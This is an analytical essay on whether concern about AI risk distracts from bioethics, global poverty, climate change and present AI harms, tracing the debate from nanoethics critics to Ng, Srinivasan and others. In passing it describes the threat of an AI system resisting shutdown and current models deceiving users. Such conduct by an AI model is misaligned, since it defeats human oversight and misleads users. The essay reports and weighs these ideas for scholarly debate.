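# Is concern about AI a distraction from bioethics and other social priorities?

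## What it means to call AI concern a distraction

To call concern about artificial intelligence (AI) a distraction is to claim that it takes attention, money or people away from something that needs them more. Bioethicists, AI researchers and commentators make this claim mostly about the fear that AI could cause human extinction. The problems they consider neglected include unequal health care, poverty, climate change, gene editing and the harm AI already does. Their opponents answer that people can work on AI and these problems at the same time, or that AI should come first.

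Bioethics is the study of moral questions in medicine, the life sciences and public health. Many of its usual questions concern patient care, such as what a surgeon must tell a patient before the patient can consent to an operation, and when doctors may stop the treatment that keeps a dying person alive. Others concern reproduction, such as whether parents may choose an embryo for its genes, and gene editing, especially changes that children would inherit. Bioethicists also ask who can get treatment and what rich countries owe to the sick in poor ones. The essay *Contemporary Challenges for Bioethics / Défis contemporains pour la bioéthique* describes a shift in the field from freedom from interference towards positive rights such as access to care. Barış, Dabbagh and colleagues, in *The Credibility of Bioethics After the Gaza Genocide*, define the field more broadly still, to include the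 biosphere, and treat the relief of suffering as the central problem. By that definition, much of the work on poverty and climate change is already bioethics.

*IAB 17th World Congress*, an introduction to papers from a world congress of bioethics, calls AI a "high-interest topic" and presents three essays on it in the same issue as papers on Islamic jurisprudence and Orthodox Christianity. Wolpe, in *We Have Met AI, and It Is Not Us*, thinks that AI differs from the older subjects of bioethics. The medical parts of our lives "are not our lives entire", Wolpe writes, and consent, transplants and even dying touch most lives only at particular moments.

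### Three kinds of concern about AI

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined existential risk as a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. In *AI and the falling sky*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) adopt a version of his definition and admit that it leaves open how widespread, severe and probable a danger has to be. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) use the term mainly for extinction because most of the public debate is about that. If AI surveillance made a dictatorship impossible to overthrow but humanity survived, that would count as an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition but not under the narrower one.

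Swoboda and colleagues describe two routes to extinction. People might cause it with AI's help, through accident or malice, for example by making a pathogen they could not have made alone. Or an AI system far more capable than its makers might pursue goals that conflict with human survival and resist attempts to shut it down. Both worries centre on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and on successors that nobody has built yet. Where the argument depends on those successors, it is speculative ethics, which is moral debate about technologies that do not exist and may never do so. The misuse route depends on them less. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 demonstration in which researchers used a drug-design AI system to generate thousands of possible chemical warfare agents.

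Effective altruism and longtermism often accompany this concern. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find where money and work do the most good. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Neither implies a particular estimate of the danger from AI, and a person who expects an AI catastrophe within twenty years can worry about it without being a longtermist.

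Present AI harms are those that AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, surveillance, deception and job loss. Jecker and colleagues give the example of a lawyer whom a US federal court fined $5,000 in 2023 for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. They also point to a preliminary study in which the language model GPT-4 gave different diagnoses and treatment recommendations depending on a patient's race or gender.

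The GPT-4 study also belongs to medical AI ethics, the part of bioethics that deals with AI in health care and health research. Vandemeulebroucke (2024), in *The ethics of artificial intelligence systems in healthcare and medicine*, lists privacy, shifts in power and systemic bias among the field's standard worries. But medical AI ethics also raises questions outside the debate about present harms. Gilbert (2026), in *When Medical AI Works Well*, points out that ethicists and regulators mostly try to stop medical AI from going wrong, while some of its most important consequences may come when it works as intended.

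### Three different comparisons

Calling concern about AI a distraction implies a comparison, and people use the word to make at least three different ones.

The best-known comparison is between existential risk and present AI harms. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) describes the complaint from AI ethics researchers that money and talent go to existential risk while regulators, academics and funders neglect serious harms that are happening now. It also notes that people on the other side sometimes dispute that this imbalance exists. Both sides of the comparison are about AI, so if the critics won the argument, a foundation might move a grant from one AI institute to another, and none of the money would go to a hospital ethics committee or a malaria clinic.

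A second complaint is that AI is taking priority over the rest of bioethics. In November 2025, Kao (2025), in *From the Editor in Chief*, told readers that the American Medical Association's ethics journal would publish nothing new after December. Ancha (2026), in *Medical ethics and AI*, notes that the association launched a Center for Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence at about the same time, and takes this as a clear sign of its priorities. Ancha, a resident doctor, has only the timing as evidence. The two decisions may share a cause, one may have led to the other, or they may be unrelated.

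The remaining comparison is between AI and problems such as poverty and climate change. Jecker and colleagues report that William MacAskill, a philosopher and leading longtermist, concedes that longtermism endorses moving resources away from present concerns such as the global poor and towards preventing existential risks. They also argue that it would be odd to halt AI development because of existential risk while doing little about nuclear weapons, climate change or antimicrobial resistance, which they assume are at least as likely to become existential threats.

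Evidence about one of these pairs does not settle another. If newspapers wrote as much about biased algorithms after the extinction warnings as before, that would count against the claim that concern about existential risk distracts from present AI harms. It would not show whether concern about AI distracts from end-of-life care. If both kinds of AI concern are growing, end-of-life care and the rest of bioethics might even have to compete with both for attention.

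Whether AI draws attention away from bioethics also depends on whether medical AI ethics counts as bioethics. If a bioethics journal that prints 40 papers a year gives 10 of them to diagnostic software instead of dying, it publishes less on dying but just as much bioethics overall. Some research also serves several priorities at once. Fiske, Radhuber and colleagues, in *Climate change and health*, say that global health and bioethics have largely not addressed AI's environmental impact on health. A grant to study that impact would fund AI ethics, bioethics and work on climate change.

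Concern about AI should also not be confused with enthusiasm for it. In a discussion of AI and health that the University of Oxford describes, participants asked whether algorithms were the best answer for communities that wanted clean water or more health workers. That is a fair question about spending on AI tools, but it does not show that worrying about AI deprives anyone of clean water, because the people who buy the tools and the people who worry about them are often different people with different budgets. It is similarly hard to tell whether the medical association's new centre reflects concern or enthusiasm, since an organisation might open such a centre for either reason or both.

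### The parts of the argument

The argument that one cause distracts from another depends on four claims: they share a limited resource, some mechanism moves that resource from one to the other, the cause it moves away from is worse off, and that loss matters. Someone can accept three of these and still reject the conclusion.

Resources differ in how limited they are. An hour of a parliamentary hearing can be used only once, and a young researcher can take only one full-time job. Philanthropic money is less fixed, because a donor alarmed by AI may give more in total. It is hardest to say how limited attention is. Swoboda and colleagues argue that it is not always zero-sum, meaning that one problem can gain attention without another losing it, and that talk of extinction may also draw people's attention to other AI risks. Survey experiments have tested a similar claim. *Big Bang, Low Bar*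 (2023) argues that any responsible regulation of AI has to address both short-term and long-term risks, so a coordinated approach is better than separate ones.

The mechanism is where most of the causal work lies. For existential risk and present AI harms, Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument from critics' statements and find four proposed effects of talk about existential risk:

- it increases hype and investment in AI
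- technology executives come to dominate policy discussions, where they argue for self-regulation
- AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks
- politicians write laws for future AI and neglect the present kind

They then ask whether each effect happens, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it draws effort away from present harms. Investment shows why the causal question needs separate treatment. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, while warnings about extinction were also spreading. But ChatGPT's success could explain both, in which case neither caused the other.

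None of these four effects would explain why malaria programmes lost money to AI safety. The likely explanation would be that donors compared causes, decided that AI safety does more good per dollar, and switched. To explain a loss to bioethics, one would look instead at the decisions of editors, deans and grant committees.

A subject can also be neglected during an AI boom for reasons unrelated to AI, so its neglect alone doesn't show that AI is a distraction. Barış and colleagues cite a review of ten leading bioethics journals that found no peer-reviewed article on the war in Gaza between October 2023 and March 2024. They attribute this to political caution, editorial gatekeeping, worries about funding and reputation, and a Western outlook in the field. Whether or not their explanation is right, it doesn't involve AI.

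Calling AI concern a distraction also implies that the loss to other priorities matters. If a foundation closes a poor programme and funds a better one, hardly anyone would call the better one a distraction. Jecker and colleagues consider a longtermist reply that present harms are insignificant because they barely change total human suffering or happiness. They themselves give special weight to groups that have already suffered disadvantage. People with these opposing views could agree on how a budget was spent and still disagree about whether anything had gone wrong.

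### Displacement and priority

Displacement occurs when one cause receives less than it otherwise would have because of another. A priority claim holds that one problem deserves resources before another, whether or not displacement has occurred. Writers easily shift between the two claims, especially when they use the word "distraction".

Richie (2022), in *Environmentally sustainable development and use of artificial intelligence in health care*, makes a claim that is almost entirely about priority. She argues that the most significant consideration about AI in health care ought to be its environmental impact, ahead of flaws in the software. That could be true even if research on software flaws had never taken money from environmental research. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* makes a conditional priority claim. It describes checkpoints on the way to extinction that would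 show when the risk had become more pressing and "may need to be prioritized". Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) also make a priority claim in *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, a blog post about their paper, where they call the concentration of power in AI companies a better place to start an ethical critique. The paper, part of a 2024 exchange among bioethicists, adds a displacement claim, that existential risk diverts attention from immediate threats.

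The claim that concern about AI displaces other work needs different support from the claim that other work should take priority. Showing displacement requires budgets, staff lists or article counts, and some idea of what they would have looked like without that concern. A claim about priority rests on estimates of how large and how tractable each problem is, and on moral argument about whose interests count for how much. Someone can consistently think that concern about AI has displaced other work and that the displacement was justified.

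### Share, amount and counterfactual

A made-up budget shows how easily people misunderstand each other about displacement. Funders have 100 units of money, with 5 going to AI and 95 to all other causes. Some years later, AI gets 20.

If AI rises from 5 units to 20 while the total stays at 100, the other causes get 80 units instead of the 95 they would have kept had AI stayed at 5. AI has therefore displaced 15 units. Most people picture this when they hear "distraction".

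But suppose the total has grown to 120. The other causes now get 100, which is 5 more than before, although their share has fallen from 95% to about 83%. A critic can correctly cite the smaller share and a defender the larger amount, but neither figure shows whether AI displaced other funding. That depends on what the other causes would have received if AI funding had not grown. If they would have received 110, AI displaced 10 units, even though they have more money than before. If they would have stayed at 95, AI displaced nothing, and its growth may even have brought them the extra 5 units, perhaps from donors who were first drawn in by AI and then gave to other causes.

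| Case | Total | AI | Other causes | Their share | What they would have had | Displaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 5 | 95 | 95% | | |
| Fixed total | 100 | 20 | 80 | 80% | 95 | 15 |
| Growing total, others on course for 110 | 120 | 20 | 100 | 83% | 110 | 10 |
| Growing total, others on course for 95 | 120 | 20 | 100 | 83% | 95 | none (a gain of 5) |

The bottom two rows describe identical budgets, so the accounts can't distinguish them. They differ in a column that nobody can observe. Researchers have to estimate its values, for instance from the trend before AI funding rose or from similar donors who never took an interest in AI.

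Displacement also differs from opportunity cost, which is the value of the best alternative use of a resource. In the case where AI displaced 10 units, its funding rose by 15, so the other 5 were new money that no other cause would have received. Those 5 units still have an opportunity cost, since they could have bought malaria nets even if their owner would otherwise have bought a yacht. A critic can therefore complain about the opportunity cost of AI work without showing any displacement, but the same complaint applies to other spending, such as on opera houses or yachts.

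Finally, the total for "other causes" can rise while funding for one of them falls. If bioethics had 2 of the original 95 units and now has 1 of the 100, it has lost half its money. Whether it lost that unit to AI or to a global health programme again depends on what would have happened otherwise.

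## The charge of wasted ethical concern before AI, 2000–2010

Before AI risk became a public issue, critics were already accusing ethicists of studying the wrong problems. In the early 2000s they criticized bioethicists, who seemed to care more about rare technologies than about common diseases. A few years later they criticized work on the ethics of nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules. The claim that ethical concern is a scarce resource came out of the nanotechnology dispute, and critics of concern about AI risk used it again in the following decade.

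### Rare technologies and common diseases

In 2004 the physician Paul Farmer and his co-author Nicole Gastineau Campos argued that bioethics neglected people who have no access to modern medicine. They drew on work with infectious diseases in some of the poorest communities in the world, where some of the field's standard questions look odd. For example, a bioethicist at a well-equipped hospital may ask when doctors should switch off a ventilator, but that question doesn't arise in a clinic without one, where the patient dies of an illness that the clinic could have treated with more money.

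Others complained that English-speaking and industrialised countries dominated bioethics, so that much of it dealt with matters affecting a small minority of humanity. Bioethicists who had worked on a project in the Democratic Republic of Congo examined this complaint in 2008. They found some evidence that attention to poorer countries was growing, and they wanted it to grow further, partly because that would broaden the field.

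A much-quoted figure about medical research seemed to show the same pattern. In 1990 the international Commission on Health Research for Development estimated that the world had spent $30 billion on health research in 1986. About $1.6 billion of that, or 5%, went specifically to the health problems of developing countries, which suffered 93% of the years of life lost to preventable early death. Campaigners rounded these figures to the "10/90 gap", meaning that 10% of the research money went to 90% of the disease.

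The slogan is less exact than it sounds. Its data were already 18 years old when Farmer and Gastineau Campos wrote, and a count of early deaths leaves out illnesses that disable people for decades without killing them. The 5% also covers only research aimed at poor countries. If a laboratory in Boston developed a drug for high blood pressure, the 5% excluded its budget, although strokes kill many people in poor countries too. The gap in useful research was therefore probably smaller than the gap in earmarked money, provided that poor patients could get the resulting drugs, and Farmer complained that they often couldn't. The figure also measures spending on medical research, so it can't show how much bioethicists wrote about poverty.

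The complaint about global health is mainly a claim about priorities. It is based on how many people lack care and how badly they need it, so it would hold even if the time bioethicists spent on ventilators had not left the poor any worse off.

### How an "if" becomes a "then"

In *If and Then*, the philosopher and historian of science Alfred Nordmann (2007) added a claim about displacement. He criticised both supporters and opponents of radical human enhancement for debating indefinitely long lives, new senses and direct links between minds and machines. He did not object to ethical debate about cosmetic surgery or Viagra, which exist and which, he thought, affect the body but leave it as limited as before.

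Nordmann's argument starts with someone saying that if we could ever conquer ageing, we would face the question of whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. Nordmann considers this perfectly legitimate. But then the speaker drops the "if" and assumes the treatment is coming. The hypothetical question becomes a demand on people living now, and anyone who doubts that the research can succeed is complicit in murder, no matter how unlikely success is. Nordmann calls this move "foreshortening the conditional" and says that through it "an imagined future overwhelms the present".

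The murder example is extreme, and the philosopher Rebecca Roache, who replied to him in 2008, noted that he doesn't attribute it to anybody. The closest remark he quotes is much milder than calling sceptics accomplices. It comes from Aubrey de Grey, a campaigner against ageing, who saw no difference between preventing death through medicine and preventing it by defeating ageing.

Nordmann's better example comes from the draft minutes of a workshop on brain–computer interfaces. Totally immobilised patients were learning to spell words on a screen by concentrating. According to the minutes, such systems handled 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 bits, or about five letters, four years later. "Assuming a similar rate of progress", patients might communicate at the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann objects that the minutes give no reason to expect that rate to continue. He thinks they rely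 tacitly on Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

The forecast is even less reliable than he suggests, because the two measurements fit both linear and exponential growth, and neither supports the forecast date of 2020. If patients kept gaining 9.5 bits a minute every year, they would reach 173 bits a minute by 2020, or about 22 letters a minute. If their speed kept multiplying by 20 every four years, they would spell 100 letters a minute in 2010 and 2,000 in 2014, and would overtake ordinary speech (roughly 150 words a minute) around 2013.

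The "then" came from a different source, a November 2006 conference where lawyers and data-protection experts discussed whether brain images need privacy protection, assuming that thoughts are physically present in the brain and that a scan could capture them. Here Nordmann objects to more than the arithmetic. A patient who spells a word chooses and sends each letter, whereas a machine that read thoughts would have to find their meaning in the brain. On some theories of language, meaning exists only between people, so a single brain would contain no meaning to find. If so, faster spelling would not lead to mind-reading, however long the trend lasted.

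Nordmann also objects to how enthusiasts shift the burden of proof. People who warned about global warming had to produce evidence, whereas Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, in a paper on enhancement, asked opponents to show that they were not merely biased towards the status quo. Nordmann finds a similar shift in a 2006 essay, where Bostrom said that assuming artificial intelligence was impossible or thousands of years away was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite. Bostrom concluded that people should consider the possibility of intelligent machines within 50 years. Nordmann accuses him of inferring equal probability from a lack of certainty. That seems unfair, because in the passage Nordmann quotes, Bostrom asks readers to consider a possibility without assigning it a probability.

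### Is the debate intelligible?

Nordmann thinks much talk of enhancement makes no sense, besides wasting concern. He argues that we can't imagine ourselves as other than we are, so we have no standpoint from which to say what a better humanity would be. Nobody can tell, for example, whether the species would improve if more people were like Gandhi, and many such people together might start fighting. People avoid this difficulty by treating a human being as a technical system with separate functions and asking for more from each, such as longer life, faster thought or less sleep.

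Roache set this charge aside in a note, saying the problem arguably doesn't exist. The charge has some force against plans to improve humanity as a whole, but most of the scenarios Nordmann complains about concern one function at a time and are easy to understand. For example, a person who has watched a parent lose their memory knows what it would mean to keep it. The question of whether brain scans should count as private data is also clear, even if no scanner can read thoughts.

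### Is ethical concern scarce?

The charge of waste has lasted the longest. Nordmann calls ethical concern a "scarce resource" and thinks nobody should waste it on futures that aren't credible, especially when developments already under way need attention. *If and Then* names several such developments. Deep-brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes that send current into the brain, was already changing patients' movements and moods. Radio tags and networked sensors were creating "smart" environments that would steer people's behaviour. New materials might matter as much as plastics had in the twentieth century.

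*Mind the gap revisited* (Nordmann and Rip, 2009) extended this complaint to the whole field of nanotechnology ethics. In 2003 three researchers in Toronto had warned that ethics was lagging behind nanotechnology. By 2009 the field had a dedicated journal, at least ten books and more than 100 papers and reports, but Nordmann and Arie Rip, who studied science and technology policy, said most of this work was too futuristic. They attributed the "over-supply of speculative ethics" to philosophers, who like hypothetical cases, and to a technology's boldest promoters, who are the first to call for an ethical debate because it makes the technology look more credible.

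Nordmann and Rip give two examples of misdirected concern. Ethicists worried about the privacy of thoughts but mostly overlooked the power of deep-brain stimulation, a treatment for Parkinson's disease, to alter personality. In nanomedicine, they worried that new tests would reveal diseases that no doctor could treat. Nordmann and Rip answer that more data do not improve diagnosis until somebody establishes which measurements go with which disease. Ethicists gave little attention to remote monitoring, which was likely to change how patients deal with doctors and hospitals.

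Nordmann assumes, but does not show, that the supply of ethical concern is fixed. An ethicist's time is limited, but his argument also requires that people who wrote about mind-reading would otherwise have written about electrodes, or that editors and funders turned down work on electrodes because they had accepted work on mind-reading. He doesn't look for such cases in either paper. He shows that some subjects were neglected while others were popular, which could be due to displacement or to a shortage of philosophers who knew any neurosurgery.

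If the number of papers on deep-brain stimulation had fallen, or had risen more slowly than in comparable fields, while papers on enhancement multiplied, that would have been some evidence that enhancement was displacing other work. Checking what individual researchers had worked on before they turned to enhancement would have given better evidence. The assumption of displacement is most plausible where a research programme has set aside a fixed sum for ethics, though that sum may change in the next budget.

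Even if Nordmann were right about displacement, following his advice might do little for Farmer's patients. Ethicists would move from technologies that don't exist to ones like networked sensors and brain surgery for Parkinson's disease, which are found mostly in rich countries and which most of the world can't afford. Both writers are suspicious of glamorous subjects, but Nordmann asks whether a technology exists or is credibly on its way, while Farmer asks who goes without treatment.

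### Roache: speculation is a red herring

Roache argued that whether a subject is speculative is the wrong question, though she did not defend immortality or mind-reading. In her view, a rule against overly speculative scenarios would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance, since somebody has to think about where research is heading before it gets there. It would also rule out some of the most important ethical projects. Someone who asked in 1780 how a society without slavery should treat the people it had freed, for instance, was discussing a future that few contemporaries expected, in order to help bring it about.

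She thought that ethicists, scientists and others should concentrate on maximising what is most valuable, and need not confine themselves to current problems or the ones most likely to arise. By this standard, a debate about patents on immortality might still be a waste of time if little of value depends on it. Farmer could also accept the standard and argue that treating tuberculosis is worth more than almost anything else on the list.

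Part of Roache's case is a reply to the philosophers John Weckert and James Moor, who had proposed a version of the precautionary principle that considers only credible threats. She argued that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already covers more than that, because by its standard a very unlikely outcome is worth preparing for if the damage would be severe enough. Suppose one danger has a 1 in 2 chance of killing 1,000 people and another has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 10 million. The expected loss is 500 lives from the first and 10,000 from the second. An ethicist who studied only likely events would choose the first, even if preparation would be equally effective against both.

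Nordmann could reply by asking where the 1 in 1,000 comes from. Engineers can estimate how often dams fail because many have stood for years, but there was no such record for machines that read minds. If the number is a guess, an enthusiast can make almost any scenario a priority by picking a large enough disaster. Roache's standard therefore doesn't remove the problem of speculation, because comparing values requires some idea of how likely each outcome is. She knew that such judgements are unreliable, since how likely people think an event is depends partly on whether they want it, whether it is familiar and whether they feel in control of it. These biases are a problem for Nordmann too, because ethicists who sort futures into credible and incredible ones share them.

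Her objection to a ban is also stronger than her objection to Nordmann, who approves of thought experiments as long as nobody mistakes them for forecasts. He also wants ethicists to examine the promises scientists make when they ask for money, which is guidance at an early stage. But this approach can miss harms that the promises don't mention. In the 1930s, refrigerator makers promised safe, odourless coolants. An ethicist who tested that promise would have found it largely true and would have had no reason to think about the ozone layer.

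### Grunwald: a growing pie

Armin Grunwald, who worked on technology assessment in Karlsruhe, examined the claim about resources directly in *Technikzukünfte als Medium von Zukunftsdebatten und Technikgestaltung* (2012), a German book that includes an argument he first published in English in 2010. He pointed out that Nordmann and Rip never say at what point a paper becomes too futuristic or how many papers lie beyond it. They also don't say how much speculative ethics would be the right amount, which one must know before calling the current amount excessive. Grunwald found a respectable amount of work on present questions, including the health risks of nanomaterials and what nanotechnology might mean for developing countries.

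He then argued that speculative work had enlarged nanoethics rather than using up its resources. The opposing view, he said, wrongly assumed a pie of fixed size, in which a larger slice for speculation leaves less for everything else. The speculative visions had attracted people who had never worked in applied ethics, such as philosophers of mind, anthropologists and theorists of artificial intelligence. Many of them would presumably never have written about the toxicity of nanoparticles.

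Grunwald doesn't count these newcomers either, so he has about as much evidence that the supply of ethical concern grows as Nordmann has that it is fixed. He does describe a plausible way for speculation to expand a field without displacing anything in it. But he goes too far when he says that the argument from opportunity costs fails altogether. If a philosopher of mind spends a year on thought-reading machines, nanoethics may lose nothing, but she could have spent that year on dementia, or on consciousness in patients who can't respond. If a field grows, speculation need not have displaced other work in it, but the new people may still not have been doing the most useful thing they could.

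His more lasting suggestion is to treat speculative work as what he calls "explorative philosophy" instead of judging it as applied ethics, the branch of ethics concerned with what people should do. Such work can clarify concepts before a practical dispute begins and identify knowledge that somebody ought to gather. It can also help people understand the present, as the debate on enhancement did by drawing attention to doping in sport and everyday life. Sometimes it bears on current decisions. In the dispute over stem cells, people weighed the rights of embryos against cures that might arrive in ten or fifteen years, if at all, and governments had to decide about the research anyway.

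*Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* also distinguishes speculation in basic moral philosophy from speculation in applied ethics and examines each separately. Michelfelder (2011), in *Dirty hands, speculative minds, and smart machines*, defends speculation within the ethics of emerging technologies, mainly because it lets people raise questions that nobody would otherwise ask. *Nanoethics as a Discipline?*, published in The New Atlantis, observes that bioethics, by contrast, took shape in the 1960s around medicine and biotechnologies that had long existed, so its founders rarely had to ask whether their subject was real.

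### Telling a credible future from an incredible one

Nordmann offers several ways to judge which imagined futures to take seriously. He wants scientists to distinguish what the laws of nature allow from what people can actually build. According to *Against nanoethics*, a blog post about a talk he gave near Edinburgh, he proposed that a committee of historians and statisticians examine Ray Kurzweil's claim that technology grows exponentially. He also wanted a scientific academy to report on whether molecular manufacturing, the assembly of products molecule by molecule, was a real possibility.

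Global warming is Nordmann's example of a credible future. It requires no new capability or breakthrough in basic science, since it follows in a physical model from what people have already done to the atmosphere. Publics and politicians concentrated on the "if", first satisfying themselves that the trend was real or highly plausible and then looking for ways to slow it. Nordmann remarks that nobody was calling for an ethics of life in a world under water.

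He proposes a different test for technologies, asking whether a scenario provides the basis for currently funded research. This works well enough for his purpose, because a vision that attracts money already affects the present, whether or not it comes true. But the test is a poor guide to what will happen, because funders can be credulous and a real danger may have no research programme behind it.

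Grunwald is more sceptical about sorting worries in advance. He says we can't know beforehand which will turn out to matter, and if ethicists wait, a technology may be too established to change by the time they address it. He agrees with Nordmann that many scenarios depend on several conditions, such as that someone manages to develop a product, that people use it and that it has a certain effect. If three such steps are independent and each has an even chance, the probability of all three is 1 in 8. In the worst cases, nobody can say why any step should go one way rather than the other. Grunwald recommends examining which parts of such visions rest on knowledge and which on hope. Hopster, in a later discussion of how to anticipate changes in values, suggests keeping to "real possibilities", meaning what is possible given history so far.

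None of these tests draws a sharp line, but they separate the cases that started the quarrel. Deep-brain stimulation passes all of them. The mind-reading machine of 2006 fails most, because it depended on an unexplained trend and an unsettled theory of what a thought is. Legislatures had little reason to regulate it, but philosophers could still usefully ask what mental privacy is and why it matters. Exploring those questions, as in Grunwald's explorative philosophy, does not require a forecast.

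## AI risk against poverty, climate change and inequality, 2014–2022

In 2014 Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about machines far more capable than people and the danger that their goals would conflict with ours. Nordmann had treated such machines as one doubtful future among many. Within a year of the book, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk were warning about them in public, and wealthy donors were paying for research on how to control them. Bostrom says in the interview *Letter from Utopia* that one of his aims was to draw more attention to the idea that AI could pose an existential risk.

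The critics who answered him named particular problems that seemed to need attention more, such as malaria, poverty, lost jobs and software already being used to decide who got hired. They mostly left aside Nordmann's general worry that ethical concern is scarce.

### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, made the best-known remark in this debate. In early 2015 he told Splinter, in an interview for *The case against killer robots*, that he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He said people might colonise Mars in hundreds of years and then pollute it, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". He thought job losses were the bigger worry. By 2017, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017), he was also saying that hype about evil AI served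 to whitewash the loss of jobs.

Ng's objection depends on two premises, that dangerous AI is very far away and that nobody can do useful work on it yet. The first is not enough on its own, because a danger a century away may still deserve work today if the work could take that long, and nobody knows how long it will take. Lukas Gloor makes this point in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

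The computer scientist Michael Littman argued that it was too early for useful work on specific safeguards for advanced AI, comparing it to engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) quote him and disagree in *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey of arguments against worrying about AI. They also quote a reply to Ng's Mars comparison: nobody is moving billions of people to Mars, but companies are already spending heavily on more capable AI, so a better comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. The reply works well against Ng but less well against Littman, because anyone planning for Mars knows that people need oxygen, whereas in 2015 nobody knew what kind of system an advanced AI would be.

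The premise that the risk was distant has held up poorly. Ng supported it by noting that English–Chinese translation software had processed far more text than a person could read in a lifetime but was still much worse than human translators. Less than ten years later, general-purpose language models translated between the two languages well enough for everyday use.

Even in 2015, many specialists expected shorter timelines than Ng did. Gloor cites a survey in which Vincent Müller and Bostrom questioned the hundred most-cited AI researchers. The median answer gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2050, though only 29 of the hundred replied. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. When asked about automating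 every occupation, the researchers gave answers that put the 50% date at 2116. The 69-year gap between answers to such similar questions is a good reason not to trust either date, but both are sooner than the "hundreds" or "thousands" of years that Ng had in mind.

Littman's premise has weakened too. Researchers can now test safety methods on systems that hold conversations, write programs and sometimes deceive their users, although these systems may be poor models of later ones.

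### Critics who didn't need AI to be far away

The philosopher Amia Srinivasan criticised effective altruists' interest in AI risk in *Stop the Robot Apocalypse* (2015), her review of a book on effective altruism by William MacAskill. Effective altruists had become known for working out which charities save the most lives per pound, but a journalist who attended their conference at Google's headquarters that summer reported that talk of existential risk dominated much of the programme. Srinivasan asks why, on their reasoning, anyone would invest in "anti-malarial nets when there's a robot apocalypse to halt". She thinks people tend to get the answers they want from calculations this uncertain, and is not surprised that this answer appeals to Silicon Valley.

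Srinivasan is a little unfair when she sums up the conclusion as a call to spend more money on computers, since the donors were mostly paying for work on making AI safe. She also complains that MacAskill ignores the deep causes of poverty, including debt, trade rules and racism, so much of her criticism would still apply if effective altruists had moved every dollar from AI to bed nets. A post on the effective altruists' forum, *Thread for discussing critical review of Doing Good Better*, nevertheless calls her review some of the most thoughtful criticism from outside the movement.

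Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016) is the text of a talk that the programmer Maciej Cegłowski gave in Zagreb. The first half gives reasons, which depend on how AI develops, to doubt that a machine could rapidly improve itself and take over. For example, Stephen Hawking's intelligence would not have helped him talk his cat into a carrier. The second half asks how the belief affects people who hold it, whether or not it is true. Cegłowski argues that if they think trillions of future lives depend on AI, they will consider it irrational to work on malaria, war or global warming. He had heard similar reasoning under communism, when the authorities explained that life would improve for everybody once they had fixed the world. He now lived in California, where he saw a rich industry doing nothing for the poor people around it.

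Cegłowski ends with a remark he attributes to John Rich, that cholera will kill many people if everyone is busy thinking about infinity and nobody repairs the drains. The force of this objection depends on how many people leave such work to think about AI. In 2016 the full-time researchers on AI risk would have fitted into one lecture hall, and probably few of them had left work like sanitation. Cegłowski has a better case about the people who run technology companies, who he says are being distracted by a crazy idea from the consequences of the mass surveillance systems they control. He also suggests that the idea could do direct harm, because people who expect data to produce superintelligence have a reason to collect as much data as they can. But advertising gave the same companies the same reason, so it is hard to know how much the belief added.

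In an October 2017 Boston Review piece about power, the data scientist Cathy O'Neil sorted people who think about the future by whether they are worried and whether they believe in a singularity, a point at which technology advances so fast that it transforms existence. She found people who fear superintelligence sympathetic but "woefully simplistic regarding current human problems". Her own group worried about software already in use, such as personality tests that screened out qualified job applicants and risk scores that led judges to pass longer sentences. She argued that it makes no difference to someone stuck in a bad job whether a superintelligence or Starbucks's scheduling software keeps them there.

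The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied within a week with *In Favor Of Futurism Being About The Future* (Slate Star Codex, 2017). He wrote that the average person would notice a catastrophic singularity because it would kill them. He complained that O'Neil described the race, sex and wealth of the people she disagreed with but never asked whether they were right. He also denied that the two camps were enemies, comparing them to climate scientists who study hurricanes that are already getting worse and others who study cities that may flood much later. As an example from AI, he cited a conference at Asilomar, California, whose organisers cared mainly about superintelligence but invited leading experts on biased algorithms. The participants signed principles that called for more work on both subjects.

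Alexander is right that O'Neil gives no argument about whether superintelligence is coming. She needs one to call worry about it a fantasy, though not to claim that existing software harms people. His evidence that the two groups get along is thin, since people can sign the same principles and still compete for the same grants. His climate comparison also assumes a common cause or remedy that he doesn't show. Greenhouse gases cause both the hurricanes and the flooding, so cutting emissions helps with both. Biased hiring software and an AI takeover are less obviously linked in this way.

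Magnus Vinding is closer to the people he criticises, because like Gloor he wants to reduce as much suffering as possible. Vinding (2018), in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*, goes through Gloor's essay paragraph by paragraph and objects that it uses "intelligence" to mean both cognitive ability and the ability to achieve goals in general. The second depends on power stations, mines, ships and factories as well as on thinking. Vinding says that cars would go no faster if everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, and that many machines already reach 15 to 40% of the maximum efficiency physics allows. A team of brilliant digital researchers would still have to wait for someone to mine and transport the materials for its next computer.

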